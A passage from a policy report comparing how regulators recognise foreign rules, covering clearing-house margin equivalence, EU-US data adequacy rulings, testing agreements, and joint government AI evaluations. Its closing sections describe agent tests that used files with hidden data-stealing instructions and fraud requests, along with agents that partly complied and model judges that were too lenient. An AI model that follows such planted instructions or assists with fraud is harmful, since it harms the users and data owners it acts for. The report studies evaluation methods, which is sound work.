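| **Clients: 100 long and 60 short** | 160 | 57 | US |
| **Clients: 100 long and 17 short** | 117 | 117 | About equal |
| **Clients: 100 long and 60 long** | 160 | 226 | EU |
| **Member's own trades: 100 long and 60 short** | 40 | 57 | EU |

Neither rule is always stricter for clients. In this model, the US rule requires more margin whenever the smaller side of the clients' positions exceeds about 17% of the larger side. A member with many clients could easily pass that level, unless most of them held positions in the same direction.

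The threshold depends on the square-root assumption, which is least reliable in a crisis, when prices may fall two days in a row. If the second day repeated the first, two-day margin would have to be double the one-day figure, and the US rule would require more margin only when the smaller side was above a third of the larger. An authority that based its comparison on calm markets could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that based it on a crash, even with identical portfolios.

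The last row of the table shows why a member's own trades were a separate issue. Both regimes allowed netting for those trades, so the US would always collect about 30% less than the EU, with no gross margin to offset its shorter period.

### The Commission's decision

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/377* (2016) follows the same division. For clients' positions, the Commission found that collecting margin on a gross basis compensates for the shorter period, and it accepted the US rule as it stood. For members' own positions in exchange-traded contracts, it made equivalence conditional on a two-day period.

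The finding on clients is plausible, but the decision states it as though it held generally. Its recitals say that the difference between net and gross collection "results in equivalent outcomes" but give no figures for the portfolios that members' clients hold. In the model, the outcomes are equal only at one degree of offsetting. Clearing houses know their members' positions, so the Commission could have asked for a sample and calculated both amounts for ordinary and stressed days. The decision doesn't mention whether it did.

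The Commission set two more conditions. One requires a US clearing house to hold enough money in advance to survive the default of the two members to which it is most exposed. EU rules required this of every clearing house, but US rules required it only of some.

The other is meant to stop margin from falling too low in quiet times and then jumping in a crisis, when members can least afford to pay. The clearing house must do the equivalent of at least one of these:

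- add a buffer of at least 25% to its calculated margin, which it can use up temporarily when requirements are rising sharply
- give at least 25% weight to data from stressed periods
- keep margin at or above the level implied by ten years of price volatility

These options come from the EU's own rules, and they don't give equal results either. Suppose recent calm data imply margin of 100 units and stressed data imply 300. The first option gives 125, the second gives 150 on a simple weighted average, and the third could vary widely depending on what happened in those ten years. EU law already treated quite different amounts of margin as adequate for the same purpose, so it would have been odd for the Commission to demand greater precision from the US.

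US clearing houses write internal rules that become legally binding once the CFTC approves them. The Commission required the extra protections to appear in those rules and did not ask the US to change its regulations. ESMA then checks the internal rules of each clearing house that applies for recognition. The conditions do not cover certain US agricultural contracts, because the businesses that use them are mostly American and outside finance, and the Commission considered the risk to the EU negligible.

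According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European Commission adopts equivalence decision for central counterparties ('CCPs') in USA*, the Commission wanted clearing houses on both sides to operate at a comparable cost to their participants, as well as safely. Lower margin makes a clearing house cheaper to use, so weaker protection also gives it a commercial advantage. Ideally, a comparison of protection would assess safety separately from cost, because a regime could be perfectly safe and still let its clearing houses undercut competitors.

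### What made the numbers comparable

These assessments depended heavily on work that regulators had already done together. The US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the central banks of Japan, Mexico and the UK all belong to the Basel Committee, so every regime in the CFTC's four orders of 2024 came from a jurisdiction that had helped write the standards behind the US bank-based approach. For clearing houses, IOSCO and a committee of central banks had published common principles in 2012. The European Commission's *EU equivalence decisions in financial services policy* (2017), a staff paper, describes equivalence as particularly appropriate where EU rules build on global standards, and of limited use where foreign rules are missing or lead to markedly different outcomes.

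Shared standards gave the regulators common terms for matching each US charge to its EU counterpart, but they don't guarantee that either regime is safe. If the Basel method underestimates some risk, two regimes that follow it can be comparable and share that weakness, and an authority that uses its own rules as the benchmark won't notice.

Being able to measure financial losses also helped. A dealer's positions have prices, so a supervisor can test a model that predicts the loss a dealer should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed that prediction two or three times. If they exceed it 15 times, the model is wrong, whichever country approved it. The US and EU charges can therefore be tested against the same evidence even if they differ in form.

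Regulators also have long records to work with. Prices change every day, and borrowers default often enough that lenders and rating agencies have decades of data. The EU used historical data and benchmarking to set the percentages in its K-factors. Some numbers are still conventions, such as a $20 million minimum, which can't be derived from default statistics. But the records limit how far regulators can reasonably disagree about the rest.

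The EU and US state AI laws considered here set no target that a supervisor could test in this way, such as a maximum yearly probability that a model contributes to a disaster.

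## Judging enforcement and government conduct: data adequacy decisions

Data protection has no testable target of that kind either. Nobody publishes how many Europeans' emails a foreign intelligence agency reads, and EU law sets no permitted number to compare it with. To decide whether personal data will be safe in another country, the European Commission has to judge whether officials there, including those who work in secret, obey their own rules. It has made this judgement about the United States three times. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first two findings, and an appeal over the third is pending.

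### From the written law to practice

Under Article 45 of the GDPR, the Commission needs an opinion from the EDPB and a vote by the member states before it can adopt an adequacy decision. A qualified majority of member states can block a draft, but the EDPB's opinion is only advisory. After adoption, the Commission must monitor the country continuously and review the decision at least every four years. It can suspend, amend or repeal the decision if protection declines.

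Equivalence decisions in finance are largely at the Commission's discretion, but adequacy decisions affect many people's fundamental rights, so judges examine them more closely. The EU General Court's *Latombe / Kommission* (2025), on the third US adequacy decision, confirms that courts must review these decisions strictly and that a country's methods of protecting data must prove effective in practice.

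The EDPB's checklist covers the content of the law, independent supervision, redress, and limits on the state's access to data. An assessor can learn something about each from legal texts, but needs other evidence to find out whether the law works. The last column of the table gives examples of this evidence.

| Subject | What the assessor can read | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| **Content of the law** | People's rights, companies' duties, rules on sending data onward | Cases in which companies had to change what they did |
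| **Independent supervision** | Who appoints and dismisses the supervisors, and what powers they have | Filled posts, completed investigations, rulings against powerful bodies |
| **Redress** | Who can complain, and to whom | Numbers of complaints, their outcomes, the remedies people received |
| **State access to data** | Surveillance laws and their stated limits | Audits by people who can read classified files, and what happened after they found violations |

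The EDPB looks for four guarantees on state access: clear and accessible rules, access limited to what is necessary and proportionate, independent oversight, and effective remedies. Assessors usually have much less of the evidence in the last column than of the legal texts, and they may have almost none for state access.

### Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield

In July 2000 the Commission found that American companies would protect European data adequately if they signed up to the Safe Harbour principles, a set of privacy rules from the US Department of Commerce. The companies certified their own compliance.

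In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about American surveillance programmes. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection commissioner about Facebook, which ran its European business from Ireland and sent users' data to the US. The commissioner declined to investigate, partly because the European Commission had found Safe Harbour adequate. The dispute reached the Court of Justice.

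The Court struck down the finding in October 2015, in *Schrems I*, without deciding whether the privacy principles were adequate. The principles bound companies but not the US government, and a company had to disregard them if they conflicted with national security requirements. The Commission had not found that US law limited what the government could do with the data, or that Europeans had effective legal protection against government interference.

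In July 2016, the Commission tried to fill this gap in its second finding, Privacy Shield. It examined the limits on US surveillance and concluded that they confined access to what was strictly necessary. For redress, it relied on a new ombudsperson in the State Department who would handle complaints from Europeans.

In *Schrems II* (July 2020), the Court disagreed on both points. One of the laws it examined was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The Court held that US law did not confine surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no rights they could enforce against the authorities in court. The ombudsperson was no substitute, because she reported to the Secretary of State, had no special protection from dismissal, and could not give intelligence agencies binding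 orders.

In both Schrems rulings, the judges could find the decisive defects in the legal texts and the Commission's reasoning, although WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), a law firm's briefing, attributes the rulings to US surveillance practices. Evidence of practice mattered mainly at the start, because Schrems's complaint would have been much weaker without the Snowden leak. Safe Harbour had been in force for 13 years by then, and the Commission had not uncovered the surveillance programmes through its monitoring.

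### A review court inside the executive

The US government responded to *Schrems II* with an executive order by President Biden in October 2022 and a regulation by the Attorney General. Under the order, agencies may collect data in bulk only for an approved intelligence priority that they couldn't reasonably pursue with targeted collection. The order and regulation also created a complaint process. A European who suspects unlawful surveillance complains to a national data protection authority, which passes the complaint to a civil liberties officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The complainant can then ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the officer's decision.

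This "court" belongs to the executive, and the Attorney General appoints its judges. In *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, Christakis, Propp and Swire explain why the US did not use its ordinary federal courts. Those courts hear only people who can show a concrete injury, and many people with privacy complaints can't. Showing one is especially hard for someone who only suspects secret surveillance.

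The third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, combines these changes with privacy commitments from participating companies. The Commission found in July 2023 that together they gave adequate protection.

There is very little evidence of how the review court works in practice. The US civil liberties officer had received no qualifying complaints by 5 November 2024, according to DataGuidance, and only one by November 2025, according to MLex's *US civil liberties board to review data-framework redress after complaint decision* (2025). One complaint is too few to show whether the court judges cases on their merits or always sides with the intelligence agencies. The small number might mean that few Europeans have grounds to complain, or that few know about the procedure or expect anything from it.

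Outsiders would learn little about how the court decides even if it received more complaints. The court tells every complainant that it either found no violation or ordered an appropriate remedy, so that its answer doesn't reveal whether the person was under surveillance.

So the Commission depends on people with access to the files. The US participants it listed for its first review of the framework, in 2024, included the departments of Commerce, State and Justice, the intelligence director's office, and the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. Almost all of them worked for the government under assessment. Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) also took part. The PCLOB is part of the executive too, but Congress set it up to check on intelligence agencies, and its members can read classified material.

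### The *Latombe* judgment

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the 2023 finding. He argued that the review court depended on the executive and that US agencies should need authorisation from a judge or independent authority before collecting data in bulk. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025.

EU law requires judges to work without instructions, and the rules on their appointment, term of office and dismissal must remove any reasonable doubt about outside influence. The General Court concluded that the US review court offered essentially equivalent safeguards, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the case. The Attorney General must follow set criteria when appointing its judges, can dismiss them only on a valid ground, and must not improperly influence their work. Latombe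 objected that Congress had not created the court by statute, but the General Court answered that the content of the safeguards mattered more than the kind of legal document containing them.

On bulk collection, the General Court read *Schrems II* as requiring at least judicial review afterwards, which the new court could provide. It also pointed to other overseers: the PCLOB, each agency's legal officers and inspectors general, a board that advises the President, and congressional committees. Only the committees are outside the executive.

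When the General Court heard the case on 1 April 2025, the PCLOB had only one of its five members. This did not affect the judgment, because the court considered only the information available to the Commission when it adopted the finding in July 2023. For later changes, the judges referred to the Commission's duty to monitor US law and, if necessary, suspend or repeal its finding.

The General Court's choice to judge the adequacy decision on the facts at the date of adoption is open to challenge. EU Law Analysis (2025), an academic blog, argues that this departed from earlier rulings in which the Court of Justice assessed adequacy decisions on the facts at the time of the case. The General Court cited rulings on competition investigations, but the comparison is imperfect because the Commission's decision to inspect a company is usually a single act, whereas an adequacy decision authorises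 new transfers every day. If judges look only at the day of adoption, they could uphold a finding long after the protection it describes has gone. However, Latombe had asked the General Court to annul the decision, and it would be odd to call it unlawful from the start because of something that happened two years later.

*Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists four grounds. The first two concern the judges' independence and the lack of a statute, and the third concerns the lack of prior authorisation for bulk collection. In the fourth, Latombe objects that the President may secretly update the list of purposes for which agencies can collect data in bulk. If the President uses that power, a foreign assessor could not tell from the published rules everything the agencies may do.

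The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Schrems had said in August that his lawyers were drafting a separate challenge. His organisation, noyb, had already argued in *EU-US Data Transfers* (2025) that the new framework has almost the same structure as the two that the Court of Justice struck down. This understates the changes, because the review court can bind intelligence agencies, which the State Department ombudsperson could not do. But both are part of the executive, and the Court has yet to decide how much that matters.

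### An oversight board without a quorum

President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in early 2025, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The board needs three members to conduct oversight.

Two of the three dismissed board members sued. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) notes that US law doesn't expressly prevent the president from dismissing members. But Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful. He wrote that an unlimited power of dismissal would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling in July. According to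 *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* by Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025), the court later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar one. The appeal appears to be unresolved, since James (2026) was still urging judges to protect the board that November in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

An assessor could have found this weakness in 2023 by asking who could dismiss the board's members and on what grounds. The General Court emphasised that the board's founding statute designed it as an independent agency, but the statute did not expressly protect members from dismissal, so their independence rested partly on presidents choosing not to remove them.

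The removals weaken the adequacy finding without destroying it. Under the framework, the Attorney General consults the PCLOB before appointing judges to the review court, the executive order encourages the board to review how the government handles complaints, and the board oversees surveillance more generally. A depleted board leaves intact a European's right to complain and a judge's protection from dismissal, but it deprives the Commission of much of its best evidence about how well either works.

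The board's recent work illustrates the loss. In April 2026 its staff published a report on Section 702, concluding that the programme has significant intelligence value and that recent reforms have improved compliance. The staff also warned that the FBI might now be searching the data too little, an unusual concern for a privacy watchdog. The American Civil Liberties Union dismissed the report as the product of a single member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A spokesperson replied that the board was following rules its members had adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum.

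The staff may be right about compliance. FBI searches for Americans' information fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. But these figures are little evidence of how the programme treats Europeans, whose communications it is allowed to target. A foreign assessor can't read the classified files, so it can't tell whether the favourable conclusion reflects what is in them or who was left on the board.

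Under Article 45, the Commission must consider whether independent supervisors exist and function effectively. The PCLOB still exists, and it has said it will review the first complaint once the government has decided it. Williams also attended a privacy conference in Venice in April 2026, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. Neither the planned review nor the conference appearance is a good substitute for a full board with members from both parties.

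### The Supreme Court and the trade regulator

Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the privacy promises of companies in the framework, have also lost their protection from dismissal. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The European Commission had written in its 2023 finding that a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

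In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, EDPB chair Talus (2026) asked the Commission in July to assess whether the ruling affects the framework. Four months later, a Commission official said the matter was under "ongoing assessment" and, like her American counterpart, played down the consequences. The American official argued that the FTC still has the power and the duty to enforce companies' commitments, and that most complaints end before they reach it. Both points are fair, but they concern what the FTC can do, whereas an independence requirement is meant to protect against a regulator that can act but holds back because the president wants it to. The Commission has a practical reason to avoid a quick answer, since more than 3,700 organisations take part in the framework.

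Some commentators claimed that *Slaughter* had also ended the independence of the Data Protection Review Court. Christakis, Propp and Swire disagree, for three reasons. The Supreme Court ruled on limits that Congress places on the president, whereas the executive imposed on itself the limits that protect the review court. The Court also left open the position of judges outside the ordinary courts, and it did not overturn earlier cases that allow protection for lower-ranking officers. Older rulings that the Court left intact hold that a regulation binds the executive while it is in force, even against the wishes of the Attorney General.

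This is a strong argument about US law as it stands, though Christakis and colleagues had defended the same design in 2022 and so have a stake in it. It also leads to the strange result that a protection Congress wrote into a statute fell, while one the executive wrote for itself survived, even though the executive's kind is easier to remove. To repeal the regulation, the executive must follow a public procedure and give reasons, but a president can revoke an executive order with a signature. The Commission tied its finding to the regulation, so it would have grounds to act after a repeal, but it would find it harder to notice if judges had become cautious because they expected a repeal.

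The consequences of losing the framework would depend on why judges struck it down. If the reason was the FTC, many companies could keep sending data to the US under standard contractual clauses, which European regulators and courts can enforce. If the reason was inadequate protection against surveillance, transfers under those clauses would be at risk too, because a contract between two companies can't stop an intelligence agency from accessing the data. The state's conduct is therefore the more important part of the assessment, and it is also harder to observe.

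### The United Kingdom and Brazil

When the Commission renewed its UK finding in December 2025, it had much more evidence. The UK's law began as a copy of the EU's, and the Commission had been monitoring it since the first finding in 2021. The main new evidence was the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. People can also challenge British surveillance at the European Court of Human Rights, an outside check that the US lacks. In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), the court ruled against an earlier British system of bulk interception.

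The EDPB's opinion on the draft was broadly favourable, but several of its concerns were about what British ministers might do later. Besides the new test for approving other countries, the EDPB raised ministers' powers to change parts of the data protection rules by secondary legislation, which Parliament scrutinises less than an act. It also raised the restructuring of the data protection authority and notices that can require companies to weaken encryption. A company that receives such a notice is not allowed to disclose it, so an assessor can study the legal power but may never learn how often the government uses it.

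The Commission renewed the UK's adequacy finding for six years, until 27 December 2031, with a review after four. It must make a fresh case to extend the finding beyond 2031, whereas an open-ended finding continues unless someone acts to end it.

The Brazil decision of January 2026 has no expiry date, but the Commission is to review it after four years. Brazil recognised the EU's protection in return. Brazil's general data protection law resembles the GDPR and took effect in 2020, so the Commission had only a few years of enforcement to examine. In its opinion on the draft, the EDPB found the two systems closely aligned, but asked for more explanation of how companies can use commercial secrecy to limit what they tell people, and of the rules for sending data on to third countries.

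The EDPB also asked how far Brazil's law applies to the police and what counts as national security there. Exemptions for policing and national security limit what the data protection authority can check. If Brazilian officials interpret national security broadly, they could exempt more of their conduct from the authority's oversight without any change to the law the Commission assessed.

### Oversight of AI developers

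Some AI oversight is also confidential or under executive control. In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the public can't obtain those reports through records requests. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is part of a government department. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models from inside the European Commission. If another government applied the GDPR's standard of independence to AI supervision, this arrangement would probably fail it.

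That standard may be too strict for supervisors who only check private companies. An AI regulator that answers to a minister can still be tough on developers, and voters can hold the minister responsible. Independence matters more when the government is also a developer's customer or wants the developer to beat foreign rivals, because ministers then have a reason to want the regulator to find nothing. Assessors should treat military and intelligence uses of AI much as the EDPB treats surveillance, and ask who outside the chain of command can see the files.

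Confidentiality is often justified, since a published report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But the assessing authority then needs another way to learn how the rules are enforced. It could ask for counts of inspections, incidents and orders to fix problems, or send officials with security clearance to read a sample of case files. If the assessed regime refuses both, the authority can confirm that a supervisor exists and has legal powers, but has no basis for finding that the supervisor uses them.

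## Recognising foreign tests and inspections instead of foreign rules

A government that can't judge how well another country enforces its laws may still be able to rely on that country's laboratory tests or factory inspections. Under this narrower kind of mutual recognition, the government keeps its own rules and only has to trust the foreign laboratory or inspector to apply them competently and report the results honestly.

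In a typical agreement, each government designates the laboratories in its territory that may do the testing. A German laboratory can check a radio made in Munich against American limits on interference, and the maker can then sell it in the United States without a second test. The maker still has to design for both countries' rules, so it saves less than it would if the US accepted German rules. Even this limited trust has been hard to establish.

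### The EU-US agreement of 1998

The EU-US mutual recognition agreement took effect in December 1998. It had six annexes, and half of them failed at first.

| Annex | US regulator | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Telecommunications equipment** | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Came into operation |
| **Electromagnetic compatibility** (interference between devices) | FCC | Came into operation |
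| **Recreational boats** | Coast Guard | Came into operation |
| **Electrical safety** | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Never worked, and the EU suspended it in 2003 |
| **Medical devices** | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Never became fully operational |
| **Inspections of medicine factories** | FDA | Stalled until the two sides rewrote it in 2017 |

The FCC annexes had several advantages. Laboratories can measure interference precisely, a faulty result rarely injures anyone, and the FCC was already handing some of its certification work to private bodies. Precise measurement alone wasn't enough, since laboratories can also measure whether an appliance gives electric shocks, yet OSHA insisted on assessing each European laboratory itself rather than accepting those that European governments designated. American exporters had little reason to push for a compromise,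 because the EU already let manufacturers declare for themselves that most electrical goods were safe.

The FDA had more to lose. If a poor inspection abroad let a contaminated drug reach American patients, Congress and the public would blame the FDA, not the trade officials who negotiated the agreement. The agency also had to trust the inspectorates of 15 member states, which differed in size and experience. The negotiators gave the FDA three years to find European inspectorates equivalent, but they could not force it to do so.

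### Clearing the medicines inspectorates one by one

The second attempt succeeded partly because Congress gave the FDA clearer authority in 2012 to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014 the FDA and the EU assessed the inspectorates country by country. EU states already audited one another's inspectorates, and FDA staff joined these audits as observers. They also reviewed each country's legislation, inspection reports, training records and rules on conflicts of interest.

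The FDA looked for "capability", a more practical standard than equivalence of the two systems. A capable inspectorate has the legal power to inspect, enough trained staff to recognise practices that could harm patients, and the means to act on what it finds. In return, the EU completed a single assessment of the FDA in June 2017.

When the revised annex came into operation in November 2017, the FDA had cleared eight countries. It cleared the last of the 28, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline. The work took about five years, even though the inspectorates already applied similar manufacturing standards. The annex left out some products, including human blood and tissues, and postponed a decision on vaccines. Both sides kept the right to inspect a factory themselves.

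Two features of this approach would suit AI. The FDA could start relying on France while still examining Germany, so the slowest country did not delay the others. The FDA also watched auditors at work, which gave it some of the evidence about practice that data protection assessors usually lack.

### Aircraft approvals and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely on each other for more complicated judgements. Under an EU-US agreement in force since 2011, the authority in the manufacturer's home territory certifies a new aircraft design. The other authority then "validates" the certificate, looking mainly at new or unusual features and at differences between the two sets of rules. It accepts most of the remaining work without repeating it.

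The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know by how much. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, so EASA, in relying on the FAA, was relying in part on Boeing.

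After the second crash, EASA and several other authorities grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. EASA then reviewed the design and ran its own test flights instead of accepting the FAA's conclusions about the repairs. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, and EASA did so in January 2021 with some requirements of its own, such as allowing pilots to switch off a false stall warning. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over company employees who do certification work and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS.

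The agreement survived. EASA said it would examine American designs more closely. It could do this without withdrawing recognition because validation had always let it choose how much to check. An agreement on AI tests would need a similar option. Much of the evidence about frontier models also comes from the developers, so a government that relies on a foreign institute's report should ask which results the institute produced itself.

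### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act allows for agreements of the 1998 kind. Some high-risk AI systems need approval from a "notified body", an independent assessor designated by a member state. Under Article 39, an assessor from outside the EU may do this work only if its country has an agreement with the EU and the assessor meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or an equivalent level of compliance. The Act's explanation of this policy, on the European Commission's *Recital 127* page, says the Commission should "actively explore possible international instruments" and in particular pursue mutual recognition agreements.

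As of December 2026, no such agreement appears to exist for the AI Act. The EU has older agreements on testing with countries including the US, Japan and Australia, but these cover only the products and laws they list.

An agreement under Article 39 would also do little for frontier models. Notified bodies assess some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI in medical devices. For most of the other high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider checks its own compliance. General-purpose models don't go through a notified body. The AI Office supervises them and can evaluate them itself or appoint experts to do so. Even if the UK and the EU signed an Article 39 agreement, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute would have no special status under the EU's rules for these models.

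### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Private certification already works across borders more easily. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires an organisation managing AI work to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An outside auditor can certify compliance. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained such a certificate.

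In accreditation, a national body checks whether an auditor is competent and impartial. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those who audit AI management. Accreditation bodies in many countries recognise one another's work, so a certificate from an accredited auditor in one country can count as evidence in another without a treaty between governments.

The auditor checks whether the company has a working process for deciding which risks are acceptable, but the company sets the criteria, so neither the accreditation nor the certificate shows that a model is safe. Two certified developers could test for the same dangerous capability and reach opposite decisions about release. The certificate may also cover only some of a company's products. It could help an authority establish that a developer has basic procedures, but it can't replace a test of the model or the independent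 audit that Illinois will require.

### Three joint tests

Government institutes have tried testing models together. Ten members, including the US, UK, EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It has published three joint exercises, all meant to improve testing methods rather than judge whether particular models were safe.

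For the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). All three set it school mathematics problems, gave it eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported initial scores of 96.4% for the US, 94.8% for the UK and 89.9% for Singapore. The teams then shared their code and logs, and traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the software that extracted its answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, which reduced its share of wrong answers from 10.1% to 3.8%.

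The institutes deliberately used different prompts for a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The F1 score, out of 100, combines precision and recall.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US** | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned to the test | 82.7 |
| **Singapore** | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| **UK** | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |

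If a law had imposed extra duties on any model that scored above 80, only the American result would have triggered them. The American and British institutes reported margins of error of 0.3 and 0.4 points, yet their scores were 9.4 points apart. These margins did not account for the effect of wording the prompt differently. A foreign government that saw only one of the scores, with its small margin, would have trusted it far too much.

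The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether safeguards work in ten languages. Singapore put harmful requests to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and people from the participating institutes judged the answers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that both models' safety scores in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of their English scores. Australia and Japan also ran the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

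Human judgement also caused variation. Some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) notes that, despite detailed guides, reviewers found room for interpretation even within a single language. For the cybersecurity part of this exercise, the institutes agreed on prompts in advance and the UK ran the tests.

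This was more efficient than the first exercise, but it provided less evidence about whether institutes working separately would agree. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led each one also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of them, although Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third. A country in that position could contribute expertise to a joint report but might be unable to check another country's results by itself.

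### Agents are harder to test

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The US did not take part. In the part Singapore led, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions to steal data. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% and 23%.

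Two more models acted as judges, and people checked their verdicts. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the people on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. For instance, when some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some of the judges let it pass. The summary figures are not fully consistent either, as one model's pass rate in English is 57.1% in the Canadian appendix and 60% in the French one.

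In the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. They agreed on a common set-up, then varied one setting at a time. Some changes, such as different prompts, had little effect. But when they raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on one set of puzzles fell by 39%.

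Results also varied when nothing in the set-up changed. Each model made ten attempts at every puzzle. Of the 79 puzzles in the easier set, Model E solved 39 on some attempts but not others, and Model F solved 45 inconsistently in the same way. The average success rate was steadier, and its uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five attempts.

Faults in the test environment may have made the models look weaker than they were. Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one puzzle named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The report also contains a reporting error. In its detailed analysis, higher temperatures hurt Model E's performance and not Model F's, but the two models are swapped in the summary and on UK AISI's web page, *International joint testing exercise*. A government that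 relied on the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how temperature affected each model.

The network has since tried to standardise its methods. Its first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends that evaluators always score answers the same way when comparing models, but lets them adapt prompts to each model when measuring the most it can do. It also warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it. The guide does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. These are among the tests that matter most for severe risks. Members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

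### Washington and Britain's early access

An institute also needs access to the model it tests. The joint exercises mostly used open-weight models, which the institutes could run without the developer's permission. The most capable models are usually closed, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests them before release only because developers volunteer to provide them.

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Politico reporting summarised in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first, and gave as a reason that "they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, announcing that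 only a set of US organisations could use it. The request also affected Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

The administration reversed itself within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again give Britain early access.

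The US had a plausible security reason for going first, since a model that is good at finding software flaws could expose American systems before anyone had fixed them. But the episode shows how little control Britain has over its own testing. An exporter of radio equipment has to send a sample to the laboratory before it can sell the product, whereas the British institute has no comparable leverage over an American developer. If the US made the same request again, Britain would have to rely on American test results whether or not it had found them trustworthy. An agreement to recognise tests would therefore need to guarantee access, much as the medicines annex preserves each side's right to inspect.

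### How far one state could rely on another's results

Some AI evaluations are repeatable enough that a government could reasonably accept a foreign result and rerun a sample of it. If two institutes run the same fixed questions on the same open-weight model, they can share code and logs to find out why their scores differ, as the three institutes did with the mathematics problems. But these tests are also the least informative about severe risks.

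The evidence doesn't yet support accepting a foreign pass or fail for an agent as final. Prompts, settings, the number of attempts and faults in the environment can change the result, and the network has not shown that institutes working separately would reach the same verdict on the same agent. Its exercises used models from 2024 and 2025, and more capable current models may perform more consistently on the same puzzles. But institutes would then need harder puzzles to find the limits of what those models can do.

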